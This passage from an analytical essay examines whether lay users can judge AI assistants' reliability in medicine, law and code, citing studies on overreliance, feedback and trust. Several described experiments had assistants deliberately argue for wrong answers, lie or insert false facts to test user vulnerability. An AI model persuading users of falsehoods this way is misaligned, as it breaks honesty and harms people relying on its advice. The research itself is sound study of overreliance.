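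The 44% figure is not a reliable estimate of a current assistant's error rate. A more recent paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), tested five models from the GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 generations on triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The options ranged from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency room immediately. The models scored 63.6% when the prompt forced them to pick a single letter and 70.1% when the wording was more natural. GPT-5.3 Instant, added later, scored 72.9% and 81.5%. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better. A wrong answer can also mean sending someone to a doctor too soon, so even the lower scores don't mean that a third of the advice was dangerous.

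Such tests give the model a complete written case. In a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) compared how well models do alone with how well members of the public do when using them. Participants read medical scenarios and had to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone identified relevant conditions far more often than the people who consulted them, and those people did no better than the control group. Users often described the case incompletely, and they didn't always include the right condition in their final answer even when the model had mentioned it.

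Those models are old, but a better model would not automatically close the gap, because part of the loss arises in the interaction between the user and the model. Physicians can have this problem too. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well.

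A recent study suggests that patients' impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to its quality. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) recruited 802 US adults through Google's health app, most of whom were preparing for a specific kind of appointment, and had them talk to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 460 surveys, patients rated how prepared and satisfied they felt, and three primary care physicians rated 272 conversations for qualities such as safety and completeness. No patient rating correlated significantly with any physician rating.

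The test was for at least a moderate correlation (above 0.30), so it could have missed a weak one. Physicians also gave favourable safety ratings to well over 90% of the conversations, so patients had very few unsafe ones to notice. The study doesn't show whether patients would recognise dangerous advice, but it does suggest that patients' feeling well prepared is little evidence that they were.

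### Law

The best experiment so far on legal advice measured preferences. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law from GPT-4o and three specialist lawyers. In the first of three experiments, 100 people in the UK rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Those who weren't told the source gave GPT-4o's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 for GPT-4o and 6.82 for the lawyers.

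Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct, so these ratings can't show overreliance. If GPT-4o's answers were better, preferring them was sensible. The ratings do show that lay people can trust a model's advice in a field where they have no obvious way to check it.

GPT-4o's wording may have made its answers more convincing. They were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) but harder to read, according to an index based on word and sentence length. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge to protect their reputations and licences and to avoid negligence claims, whereas language models often sound more certain. That caution may have made the lawyers less convincing in this experiment, although someone who can't check the law might reasonably want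 an adviser who faces consequences for being wrong.

In the first experiment, the half of participants who knew the source showed no such preference. They rated GPT-4o's advice 7.42 on average and the lawyers' advice 7.30. Their ratings of the lawyers' advice were about half a point higher than the other group's, although the texts were the same. They may have used the lawyers' profession as a credential, as Goldman would advise, or felt that they ought to prefer a human expert, as Schneiders and colleagues suggest.

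In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or a machine had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Being able to recognise a machine's style doesn't mean they could recognise bad legal advice.

Acting on the advice often wouldn't show whether it was good either, whereas a car that still won't start shows that a repair was inadequate. One of the 18 questions came from someone whose father had received a ticket after getting stuck on a speed bump and fleeing from an angry driver. The lawyer thought that the circumstances, if proved, might lead to a much lower penalty than the maximum of £1,000. If the father followed other advice and was fined £400, he wouldn't know how much a better defence would have saved him.

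### Programming

Code seems to be an exception, because the user can run it. Even someone who can't read the program can see that a button does nothing or that the totals are wrong, and can tell the assistant. This makes much of programming an experience good, or even a search good if the user can try the program before relying on it.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a woman who doesn't program made an app by vibe coding, which means producing software mainly by describing it to a language model. She wanted the app for managing school trips, a problem that she and her colleagues had at work. She drew up a specification, had Google AI Studio write the app, tested it and got the bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with the app she wanted. She had more practice than many beginners, because she had just finished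 a course in which she made more than 20 things with Google's AI tools, and a single success doesn't show how often others fail.

Her testing worked partly because she knew about school trips, so she could recognise a wrong passenger list without understanding the code that produced it. But if such an app stores pupils' names and medical conditions, it also needs to keep outsiders from getting at them, and she could use the app every day without finding out whether it does. A security flaw usually doesn't interfere with ordinary use, so the first sign of one may be a theft of data, and even that may go unnoticed if the thief is careful.

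Perry and colleagues reported in 2023 that even people who could program wrote less secure programs with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, than those without it, and were more likely to believe their programs were secure. Codex is long obsolete, so the experiment is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is today. The false confidence will probably last longer, since it came from people's inability to see the flaws.

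A recent comparison suggests that coding assistants still leave security flaws in their work, especially when the request doesn't mention security. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had one coding assistant write six web applications twice, once from an ordinary request and once from the same request with security requirements added. Testing confirmed 51 security problems in the ordinary versions and 24 in the others, and only the ordinary versions had problems rated high or critical. Manual testing alone found the most serious flaw, so a user who relied on automatic security scanners would have missed it. The study covered six applications with one attempt at each version, so the exact numbers could easily have been different.

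Someone without training may not know that these requirements exist, let alone how to write them. Some decisions are also hard to find in the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that AI agents now make choices about an application's structure, including which parts trust which others, with little human review. For example, an application might check passwords correctly but let any logged-in customer open every other customer's file. Every page would work as the owner expected, because the owner would only open the files they were supposed to see.

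### Facts the user leaves out, and facts missing from the reply

As noted earlier, lay users have trouble knowing what to tell the assistant, and the security requirements are one example. Lay users also can't see what is missing from the answer. They can look up a false statement, but an omission gives them nothing to check. A reply in which every sentence is true can still badly mislead them.

In one example published by Schneiders and colleagues, someone building a metal fence wrote that the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council, asking about alternatives and consulting a lawyer. According to the human lawyer, a fence that meets certain height requirements doesn't need planning permission, and the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or stands in a conservation area or national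 park. The answer depended on a fact that the user hadn't mentioned and probably didn't know was relevant. GPT-4o's reply mentioned conservation areas, but not that the fence might not need permission.

In another case, a landlord was threatening to evict a tenant over a dog, despite having promised when the tenant moved in that a dog was fine. GPT-4o wrote that verbal consent could change the terms if there was evidence of it. The lawyer thought this would be hard to argue, and warned that the lease might contain a clause allowing changes only in writing, which the courts would uphold. The tenant could have checked the lease for such a clause in five minutes, but only if told to look for it. The lawyer also left something out, since only GPT-4o suggested contacting a housing charity.

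Users can also supply incorrect facts. The person with the speed-bump question named a law that doesn't exist under that title. GPT-4o repeated the name and explained what the supposed law prohibited. The lawyer worked out which act the ticket probably referred to, and noticed that the user had written "rode", which left it unclear whether the father had been in a car. A lay user reading GPT-4o's fluent reply would have no reason to suspect that it had missed these points.

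Medical answers have the same weakness. When an American football player asked how to tape his hands to prevent injury, the doctor quoted by Shekar and colleagues warned that rolled-up tape can tighten and cut off circulation. GPT-3 described two ways of taping but did not mention this risk.

Assistants can ask for missing facts when their developers instruct them to. Tan and colleagues made such questions one of five steps in a structured preparation for a medical appointment, and compared the whole preparation with a plain chatbot. All participants used the same model and interface, and only the hidden instructions differed. The control chatbot had minimal instructions, while the others had to ask about the visit, symptoms and medical history, explain what to expect, and help the patient prepare questions. Physicians rated every step of the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the guided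 conversations and 50.6% of the control ones. They rated the gathering of facts from the patient comprehensive in 74.6% and 63.9%, respectively.

Guidance therefore helped, but about a third of the guided conversations still fell short on at least one step. The physicians also saw only completed conversations, and more than 40% of patients' conversations ended early. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions, because the guided chatbots had several other tasks and were meant to gather only enough facts to tailor their help. It may matter more to an ordinary user that the control group used the same model, with shorter instructions that did less to prompt questions.

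Tests of models can hide this problem or make it worse. One of the triage prompts required the model to answer even if it would normally ask for clarification. This makes answers easy to score, but it rules out questions that could have filled the gaps in a poor description. A real patient may describe chest pain without mentioning that it spreads to the arm, and the assistant must either ask or answer without that information.

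A second source can also help catch omissions, even if it isn't fully independent of the first. If a second assistant mentions the clause about written changes, the tenant knows to look for it and doesn't have to decide which assistant is more reliable. This is true even if both assistants were trained on the same websites. But it works only when the second reply contains the missing fact and the user can follow it up, and a longer list of considerations can leave a worried person unsure which ones matter.

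### Missing errors that were there to find

Users sometimes miss errors that they are able to catch. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 participants as they worked with GPT-4 on three everyday tasks. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to give a wrong ranking, alter 11 facts in the article and include 20 false details about the trip, such as wrong admission prices. For the summary and the trip plan, they measured overreliance by how many of these errors remained in participants' final work.

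Answers to these tasks are easier to check than answers to a legal question, because the article was on the screen next to GPT-4's version and participants could search the web for admission prices. The study therefore shows how people miss errors when they have a fair chance of catching them.

Mouse and keyboard records showed that in the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept few did so one to three times a minute and often edited the text afterwards. They also tended to start the summary and trip-planning tasks by reading the instructions or the article before turning to GPT-4, a pattern that never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. One of them reported starting with "a rough outline in my mind". In the survival task, some people with high overreliance went back to GPT-4's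 list for every item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds.

As in Dijkstra's experiment on wrong advice, the direction of causation is unclear. Careless work may have led people to miss errors, but people who already trusted the assistant may have seen less reason to be careful. Some of the patterns come from very few participants (seven, for the rapid page-switching). The 15-minute limits and the instruction to use GPT-4 probably made everyone more likely to copy.

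The careful participants could also start from their own idea, since making a rough plan for a weekend in Copenhagen takes no training. A person with an unfamiliar rash usually can't form their own idea first, although reading the medicine's leaflet before asking the assistant might help.

A small group in the survival task became doubtful, paused for a long time and typed a question to GPT-4, but eventually accepted its ranking. GPT-4 had been instructed to defend the wrong ranking with plausible reasons, so asking it for an explanation only produced a better argument for that ranking.

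## Learning how reliable an assistant is, with and without feedback

A user who can't judge an individual answer may still learn how reliable an assistant is from its track record, as Goldman argued. But this requires finding out which answers were right, and users don't find that out on many subjects they ask about.

Ground-truth feedback means learning from an independent source whether an answer was right. With it, a user can judge an assistant's reliability without knowing the subject, and even a short record can be informative. Suppose each question has two options, and the user wants to know whether the assistant is right 90% of the time or no more often than chance. Four right answers in a row are about ten times as likely at 90% accuracy as at 50% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06).

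A user who keeps a count like this learns how far to trust the assistant on average, which is all user A knew. They could do better by keeping separate counts for recipes and for tax, but each count would need its own series of questions.

### Counting agreements instead

A user without feedback can still count how often the assistant's answer matches the one they would have given. How much they learn from this depends on how good their own answers are.

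Call the probability that the user is right *a* and the probability that the assistant is right *r*. On a two-option question they agree if both are right or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent,

P(agree) = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*r*

When *r* rises by one percentage point, agreement therefore rises by 2*a* − 1 points. For a user who is always right, agreement rises by a full point and equals the assistant's accuracy. For a user who guesses, *a* is 0.5 and the rise is zero, so they agree with the assistant half the time no matter how accurate it is. If *a* is below 0.5, as it can be on trick questions, a better assistant agrees with the user less often.

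The table compares an assistant that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 50% of the time. The last column shows roughly how many questions a user needs to distinguish them with a standard statistical test. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the assistant is right 50% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting the better assistant.

| What the user counts | Rate if the assistant is right 90% of the time | Rate if it is right 50% of the time | Questions needed |
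|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, with feedback | 90% | 50% | 10 or so |
| Agreements, user right 80% of the time | 74% | 50% | About 30 |
| Agreements, user right 55% of the time | 54% | 50% | About 1,200 |
| Agreements, user guessing | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

An assistant can easily do better than a coin flip, so users will more often want to know whether it is right 90% or 80% of the time. The same test for this takes about 110 questions with feedback, but without feedback it takes about 460 for the user who is right 80% of the time and nearly 20,000 for the user who is right 55%.

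Users also need to know how good they are themselves. Solving the formula for the assistant's accuracy gives

*r* = (P(agree) − (1 − *a*)) ÷ (2*a* − 1)

Suppose a user is right 55% of the time but believes they are right 80% of the time. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the two agree on 54% of questions. The user puts 0.8 into the formula as their own accuracy and concludes that the assistant is right about 57% of the time. An overconfident user can therefore count carefully for years and still dismiss a very good assistant.

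Users who are often wrong can judge an assistant's reliability from fewer questions when each question has more answer options, because the user and the assistant will often choose different answers when both are wrong. With five options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other four, the user who is right 55% of the time agrees with the 90% assistant on about 51% of questions and with the 50% assistant on about 33%. About 60 questions are then enough to tell the two assistants apart, compared with 1,200 when there are only two options. The gain will usually be smaller in practice because real mistakes tend to cluster on popular misconceptions. A user with no first answer, like the parent asking about two medicines, has nothing to compare with the assistant's answer.

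The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. If a user and an assistant are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions. If the assistant makes exactly the user's mistakes, they agree on all of them, and the user has no way to notice the shared errors. For example, an assistant that learned a common myth from the web will agree with everyone who believes it. Counting agreements is also useless if the user states an opinion first and the assistant changes its answer to match.

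### Learning about advisers without being told the answers

Psychologists studied this kind of learning with human advice long before chatbots existed. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinions, that advisers acquire reputations quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Participants guessed the years of historical events and saw an adviser's best guess with a range. According to Jones and colleagues, participants could adjust to the quality of the advice even when nobody told them the right year.

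Participants might have judged the adviser's reliability in several ways. A range as wide as 1100 to 2020 suggests that the adviser has no idea. Participants might also have recognized that a guess of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution is absurd, and a guess of 1778 may help them recall a date they half remember. Someone who knows no history could use only the width of the range.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) tested whether people use agreement with their own answers to judge how reliable an adviser is. Participants briefly saw two boxes of dots, judged which held more, heard a simulated adviser's opinion and answered again. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone's first answers about 71% correct. In the first experiment, two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and each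 appeared about 100 times. The 46 participants were more influenced by the accurate advisers, and this effect did not differ reliably between those who received feedback after every answer and those who didn't.

Pescetelli and Yeung think people weight agreement by their own confidence. An adviser who disagrees with me is probably wrong if I am sure of my answer, but disagreement is only weak evidence of a mistake if I was guessing. In the formula, this means counting mainly the questions on which *a* is high. A user who is right only 55% of the time overall might be right 80% of the time when they feel sure, and they could then learn as much about the assistant's reliability from about 30 of those questions as from 1,200 of the usual mixture. The method fails if their confident answers are no more accurate than the rest.

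Judging an adviser by agreement also fails if the adviser shares the person's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisers' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with the participant. Participants without feedback rated the agreeing advisers as more competent and did not consistently distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, although accuracy had a weak effect on how much the advice influenced them. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, but people still rated agreeing advisers somewhat higher than their record justified.

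The third experiment held accuracy and overall agreement constant and varied when the advisers agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were already sure, although the difference from one of the other two advisers was not statistically reliable. With feedback, they gave that adviser the lowest ratings. An adviser who mostly confirms what people are already sure of adds little, and participants apparently noticed this only when they could see the correct answers.

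In nine experiments with 360 participants, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose their adviser. Two of the comparisons fit the formula well. In the dots task, where participants were right 71% of the time, an adviser who was right 80% of the time agreed with them on 62.6% of questions, and one who was right 60% of the time agreed on 54.2%. After 60 questions with each adviser and no feedback, participants chose the more accurate one 57% of the time. In a task about historical dates, participants were right only 59% of the time, so the two advisers' agreement rates were closer, at 55.4% and 51.6%. Without feedback on this task, participants chose the more accurate adviser 45% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. With feedback, they chose the more accurate adviser 67% of the time.

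The weaker result on dates could also be due to limited practice, since participants had only 15 questions with each adviser. But even in the dots task the preference was slight, perhaps because those two advisers were hard to tell apart by counting agreements. With the same test as above, one person would need about 540 questions with each adviser to do so.

When participants chose between an accurate adviser and one that often agreed with them, those without feedback had no preference on average, though some always chose the accurate adviser and some always chose the agreeing one. Participants with feedback on the dates task chose the agreeing adviser only 17% of the time. Feedback largely removed the preference for agreement here, whereas some of that preference remained even with feedback in the dots experiments of Pescetelli and Yeung.

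People seem to treat software in much the same way. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. A machine-learning model also made a prediction. On the first 20 cases, which the researchers had chosen because most people feel sure about them, the model's prediction matched the majority's in 40%, 70% or 100% of cases. Participants weren't told how the dates had turned out. The more often the model's predictions had matched their own, the more they followed it on the next ten cases.

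In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases what share of them the model had got right. Reliance then depended mostly on this figure and no longer on agreement. This is encouraging for lay users because someone else can give them an accuracy figure, though it has to cover the kind of question they are asking.

### An assistant that is always wrong

Unlike these advisers, an assistant can argue that its answer is right. Its explanation might help users notice bad reasoning, or it might lead them to abandon good reasoning. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on this in which they controlled the assistant's track record.

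Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. On the first four, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always for the wrong answer, and a mixed one for the right answer twice. On the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

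The first experiment had 123 students, who talked with GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of them, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. The students did learn from the assistant's record, but most still followed the unhelpful assistant after seeing it fail on all four earlier questions. Given how unsure they were, they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

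Participants knew that the unhelpful assistant was unreliable. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7. But they could not tell why it had failed. They thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

Learning about the assistant also did not help students judge the particular answer in front of them. Across the three groups, students gave up a wrong answer in 76% of cases when the assistant argued for the correct one, and gave up a right answer in 82% of cases when it argued for a wrong one. The difference could easily be due to chance. In the terms of the judge-advisor design, relative AI reliance was 76% and relative self-reliance was 18%. These add up to 94%, while someone who switches at random scores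 100%. Students' accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students and no feedback. The assistant's record now made no difference, and the helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students respectively.

Students could tell true arguments from false ones to some extent. When the assistant disagreed with them on their first question, it persuaded 88% if it was arguing for the correct answer and 54% if it was arguing for an incorrect one. But those who resisted a false argument did not become warier of the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. That seems plausible, and it would mean that users learn less from catching an occasional mistake than one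 might hope.

### Conversations, hints and human advisers

The third experiment provides the best evidence of the four on what feedback does, because it was the largest, with 420 students, and assigned feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder, because the fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had a conversation with the assistant, and the other half got a bare hint, a single message naming the supposedly correct answer without reasons. The table gives the percentage who abandoned their right answer.

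| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The assistant's record mattered a lot when there was feedback. Without feedback, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, including the unexpected one in which the unhelpful assistant did better.

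It looks alarming that 67% of those students gave up something they had known, but it is hard to blame them. The assistant had been right all four times before, including twice when it corrected a mistake they had been confident about. A good record is a reason to trust the next answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

Conversation was far more persuasive than a hint (42% against 17% overall). Yet on the main measure, a good record did not help the conversational assistant significantly more than it helped the hints. Students may have learned only that this source tended to be right, without forming any special bond with it over five chats. When the assistant contradicted students on the opening questions, which had no feedback, those who could talk to it came round to true answers more often than to false ones (81% against 48%), but those who saw only a hint did not (25%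 against 32%).

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online, replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and added human advisers, who were other participants told which answer to argue for. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback, and both AI and human advisers were either helpful or mixed. Across all five questions, people ended up choosing the assistant's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. On the fifth question, a helpful assistant persuaded 90% of people and a mixed one 55%. A good record made little difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% when helpful and 45% when mixed.

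The human advisers were lay people, so this result does not show a preference for machines over experts. They were arguing about physics, often for an answer they had not chosen, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the assistant's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations (one said that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall"). Feedback may have confirmed that such an adviser was right, but the explanation would have undone much of the resulting gain in trust.

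An unconvincing explanation can help the listener spot a wrong answer. In a study with a judge-advisor design, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. The share persuaded by the truth and the share not persuaded by the falsehood add up to 1.32 for human advice and 1.15 for GPT-5's. The difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that fluent arguments make wrong answers harder to spot.

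The experiments give little evidence that users start out wary and come to trust an assistant as it answers correctly. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with on the first question, before it had any track record. After four right answers, the share was 90%, which is not a reliable increase. Feedback mostly worked by lowering trust in assistants that made mistakes.

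In the first three experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Few of the students called themselves advanced, so the results are weak evidence of how a professional physicist would fare.

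### How far the results reach

In these experiments, Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to lie. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake may instead hedge, or correct itself when the user objects. Even under these instructions, models conceded 54% of the time when they had to defend the wrong answer to a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. GPT-5 never conceded in the fourth experiment, but the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused most of the problems.

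No real assistant is wrong every time. One that was would be very useful on two-option questions, because a user who knew its record could choose the other option. The comparison between the helpful and mixed assistants is more realistic, and there the first experiment found a weaker difference, which was significant for changes in confidence but not for changes of answer.

The finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, who made up the first three samples. The only experiment with a broader sample always gave feedback. The students earned nothing extra for being right, had five short conversations in a single sitting, and were not allowed to look anything up. Somebody deciding whether to take a medicine would probably try harder. The questions were also short puzzles that the researchers picked because people do badly on them.

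The most important limit follows from the formula for agreement: when *a* is 0.5, people can learn nothing about an assistant's reliability from how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues created this case by choosing four opening questions of which each participant had got two right and two wrong. The helpful assistant agreed with participants on the two they had got right, and the unhelpful one agreed on the two they had got wrong, so both agreed exactly half the time. Weighting by confidence could not help, because the researchers had picked both right and wrong answers that participants were confident in. They chose the questions this way to rule out the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung had observed.

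Without feedback, participants could judge reliability only by the quality of the arguments, which was not enough. The experiments don't rule out that people can learn from agreement when it is informative. For example, a nurse who asks an assistant about nursing may learn a good deal about its reliability without anyone marking its answers.

For a lay user, however, the artificial case may be fairly close to the real one. Students in the first experiment were right on 49% of all 30 questions, which makes agreement useless even without the special selection. When participants were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were still wrong. At 55% accuracy, the third row of the table of questions needed, somebody who counted only their surest answers would need about 1,200 of them. Participants were that confident about only a fifth of the questions, so they would have to ask nearly 6,000.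 People will do better than this on ordinary questions in their own field, but they often bring an assistant questions they can't answer.

### Feedback that comes late, mixed with luck, or never

Outside the laboratory, users don't see the correct answer after each conversation. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time, that the result of a job application depends on much besides the advice, and that historical, interpersonal and political questions may never get a decisive answer.

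Luck has the same effect on learning as a user's own poor judgement, and a similar formula describes it. Suppose a good outcome follows right advice with probability *g* and wrong advice with probability *b*. Then

P(good outcome) = *gr* + *b*(1 − *r*)

and each extra point of accuracy raises the rate of good outcomes by *g* − *b* points. Say that a rash clears within a fortnight in 90% of cases with the right cream and in 70% with the wrong one, because most rashes clear anyway. An assistant that picks the right cream 90% of the time will see 88% of its users' rashes clear, and one that picks it half the time will see 80% clear. To tell the two apart with the same test as before, a user would need about 175 rashes.

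A hospital, or a developer with permission to follow up with its users, could collect that many cases in a month. But an individual's experience with an assistant's medical advice is almost worthless as evidence of its accuracy, however convincing each recovery feels. Experience is better evidence when *g* and *b* are far apart. For example, a spreadsheet formula either gives the total the user expected or doesn't, and bad luck rarely affects the result.

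Feedback can also come too late to help a user judge an assistant's reliability. A person who follows an assistant's pension advice may wait decades for the result, and by then the developer will have replaced the model many times. Even after a few months, the user may not remember what the assistant said and what they decided for themselves.

Some decisions also prevent users from ever getting feedback. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that uses a model to help choose its students and never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Similarly, a tenant who moves out because an assistant says they have no case will not learn what a court would have decided. Users will mainly discover the mistakes in which the assistant encouraged them to act, so over-cautious advice can appear never to be wrong.

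Users can also distort the record by choosing which answers to check. User B checked only the 20 answers out of 100 that B doubted, and found 8 errors. If B took these 20 as typical, B would conclude that the assistant is right 60% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Checking a few answers picked at random would give a fairer estimate, although it is a poor way to catch errors.

Programming gives users fast feedback on some parts of an assistant's work and none on others. After a few weeks of correct passenger lists, the woman who made the app for school trips could reasonably feel that the assistant was reliable, but she would have evidence only about the parts of the app she could see.

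Users can avoid some of these difficulties by asking questions they already know the answers to. A surgeon might ask an assistant 20 questions about surgery before asking it about a lease. Because *a* is close to 1 for the surgery questions, each reply works almost like ground-truth feedback, and the surgeon will soon have a fair idea of how well the assistant answers them, though that record may not carry over to leases.

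## Carrying trust from one field to another

Testing an assistant on surgery helps a surgeon who wants advice about a lease only if ability in one field goes with ability in the other. Many users probably rely on this assumption without noticing. Take a programmer who has spent a year checking an assistant's code by running it. She now wants to leave her flat early and asks the assistant what her tenancy contract allows. She can't judge the answer, but she trusts it because the code was nearly always right. Her reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

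1. The assistant was right when I could check it.
2. An assistant that is good at code is probably good at tenancy law too.
3. So it is probably right about my contract.

A year of working code is good evidence for the first premise, at least for the faults that show up when a program runs. But it is no evidence that assistants that are good at code also tend to be good at law. Suppose that half of all assistants are good at tenancy law and right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 50% of the time. With no other information, the programmer should expect an answer to be right 70% of the time. If 80% of the assistants that are good at code are also good at law, she should expect 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). If the two abilities were unrelated, she should still expect 70%. In either case, a second year of checking code would not raise the figure, because she already knows that the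 assistant is good at code.

Even if performance in the two fields is strongly linked, she may be able to infer less from one about the other than she thinks. A pupil can be top of the class in both maths and French and still get 95% in one and 60% in the other. Similarly, the assistant that is best at code may also be the best at tenancy law and still get a lot of tenancy law wrong.

### Why the inference works better for people

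We often reason this way about people, and it usually works. Somebody who can solve hard problems in a field can nearly always solve the easy ones, and a person who is careful at work is often careful elsewhere. But few of us would ask a good plumber about a pension. Trusting a capable friend on a new subject is fairly safe partly because friends tend to admit when they don't know much about it. If the programmer asked a colleague about her lease, the colleague would probably say so. An assistant, however, may write about the lease as fluently as it writes about code.

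Assistants can also have jagged performance, meaning that they fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks people find hard. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which passed an MBA course exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

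There are reasons to expect an assistant's reliability to differ between code and tenancy law. Developers can easily train and test a model on code by running what it writes, but they have no equivalent automatic test for leases. A programming language is also the same everywhere, whereas tenancy law differs between England and Scotland. On the other hand, the same model does both jobs, and being able to follow a long document full of definitions and exceptions helps with both. The programmer's year of experience with code is therefore probably some evidence of how reliable the assistant is on tenancy law, but it is hard to say how much.

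### What people infer from a model's answers

People seem to expect ability in one field to predict ability in another, even more for an AI than for a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 US crowd workers answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy in each topic to that of the human players, so both were about equally uneven across topics. Participants still expected the AI's scores in different topics to be much more closely related than the person's, even if they saw the actual scores after every set.

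After the first round, participants who saw a weak AI's results lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for maths and video games had been too low to begin with. They learned something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but after 16 sets their estimates for the topics were still too close together. The experiment took place in January 2023, when few people had much experience with assistants, so the expectation that an AI performs similarly across topics may be weaker now.

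Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, maths and literature. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses in total.

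They then trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would revise their beliefs. It predicted a revision in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect people's beliefs about arithmetic.

This seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, but one answer is very little evidence. A person may sensibly ignore it without believing the two abilities are unrelated. Kelly's participants saw scores on whole sets of questions, which is closer to the programmer's year of experience.

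A more capable model can be less useful if its users generalise badly about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. One can do nothing else, and its user learns to ask it only about arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and its user concludes that it can do any maths. If the second user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while the first user gets no wrong answers.

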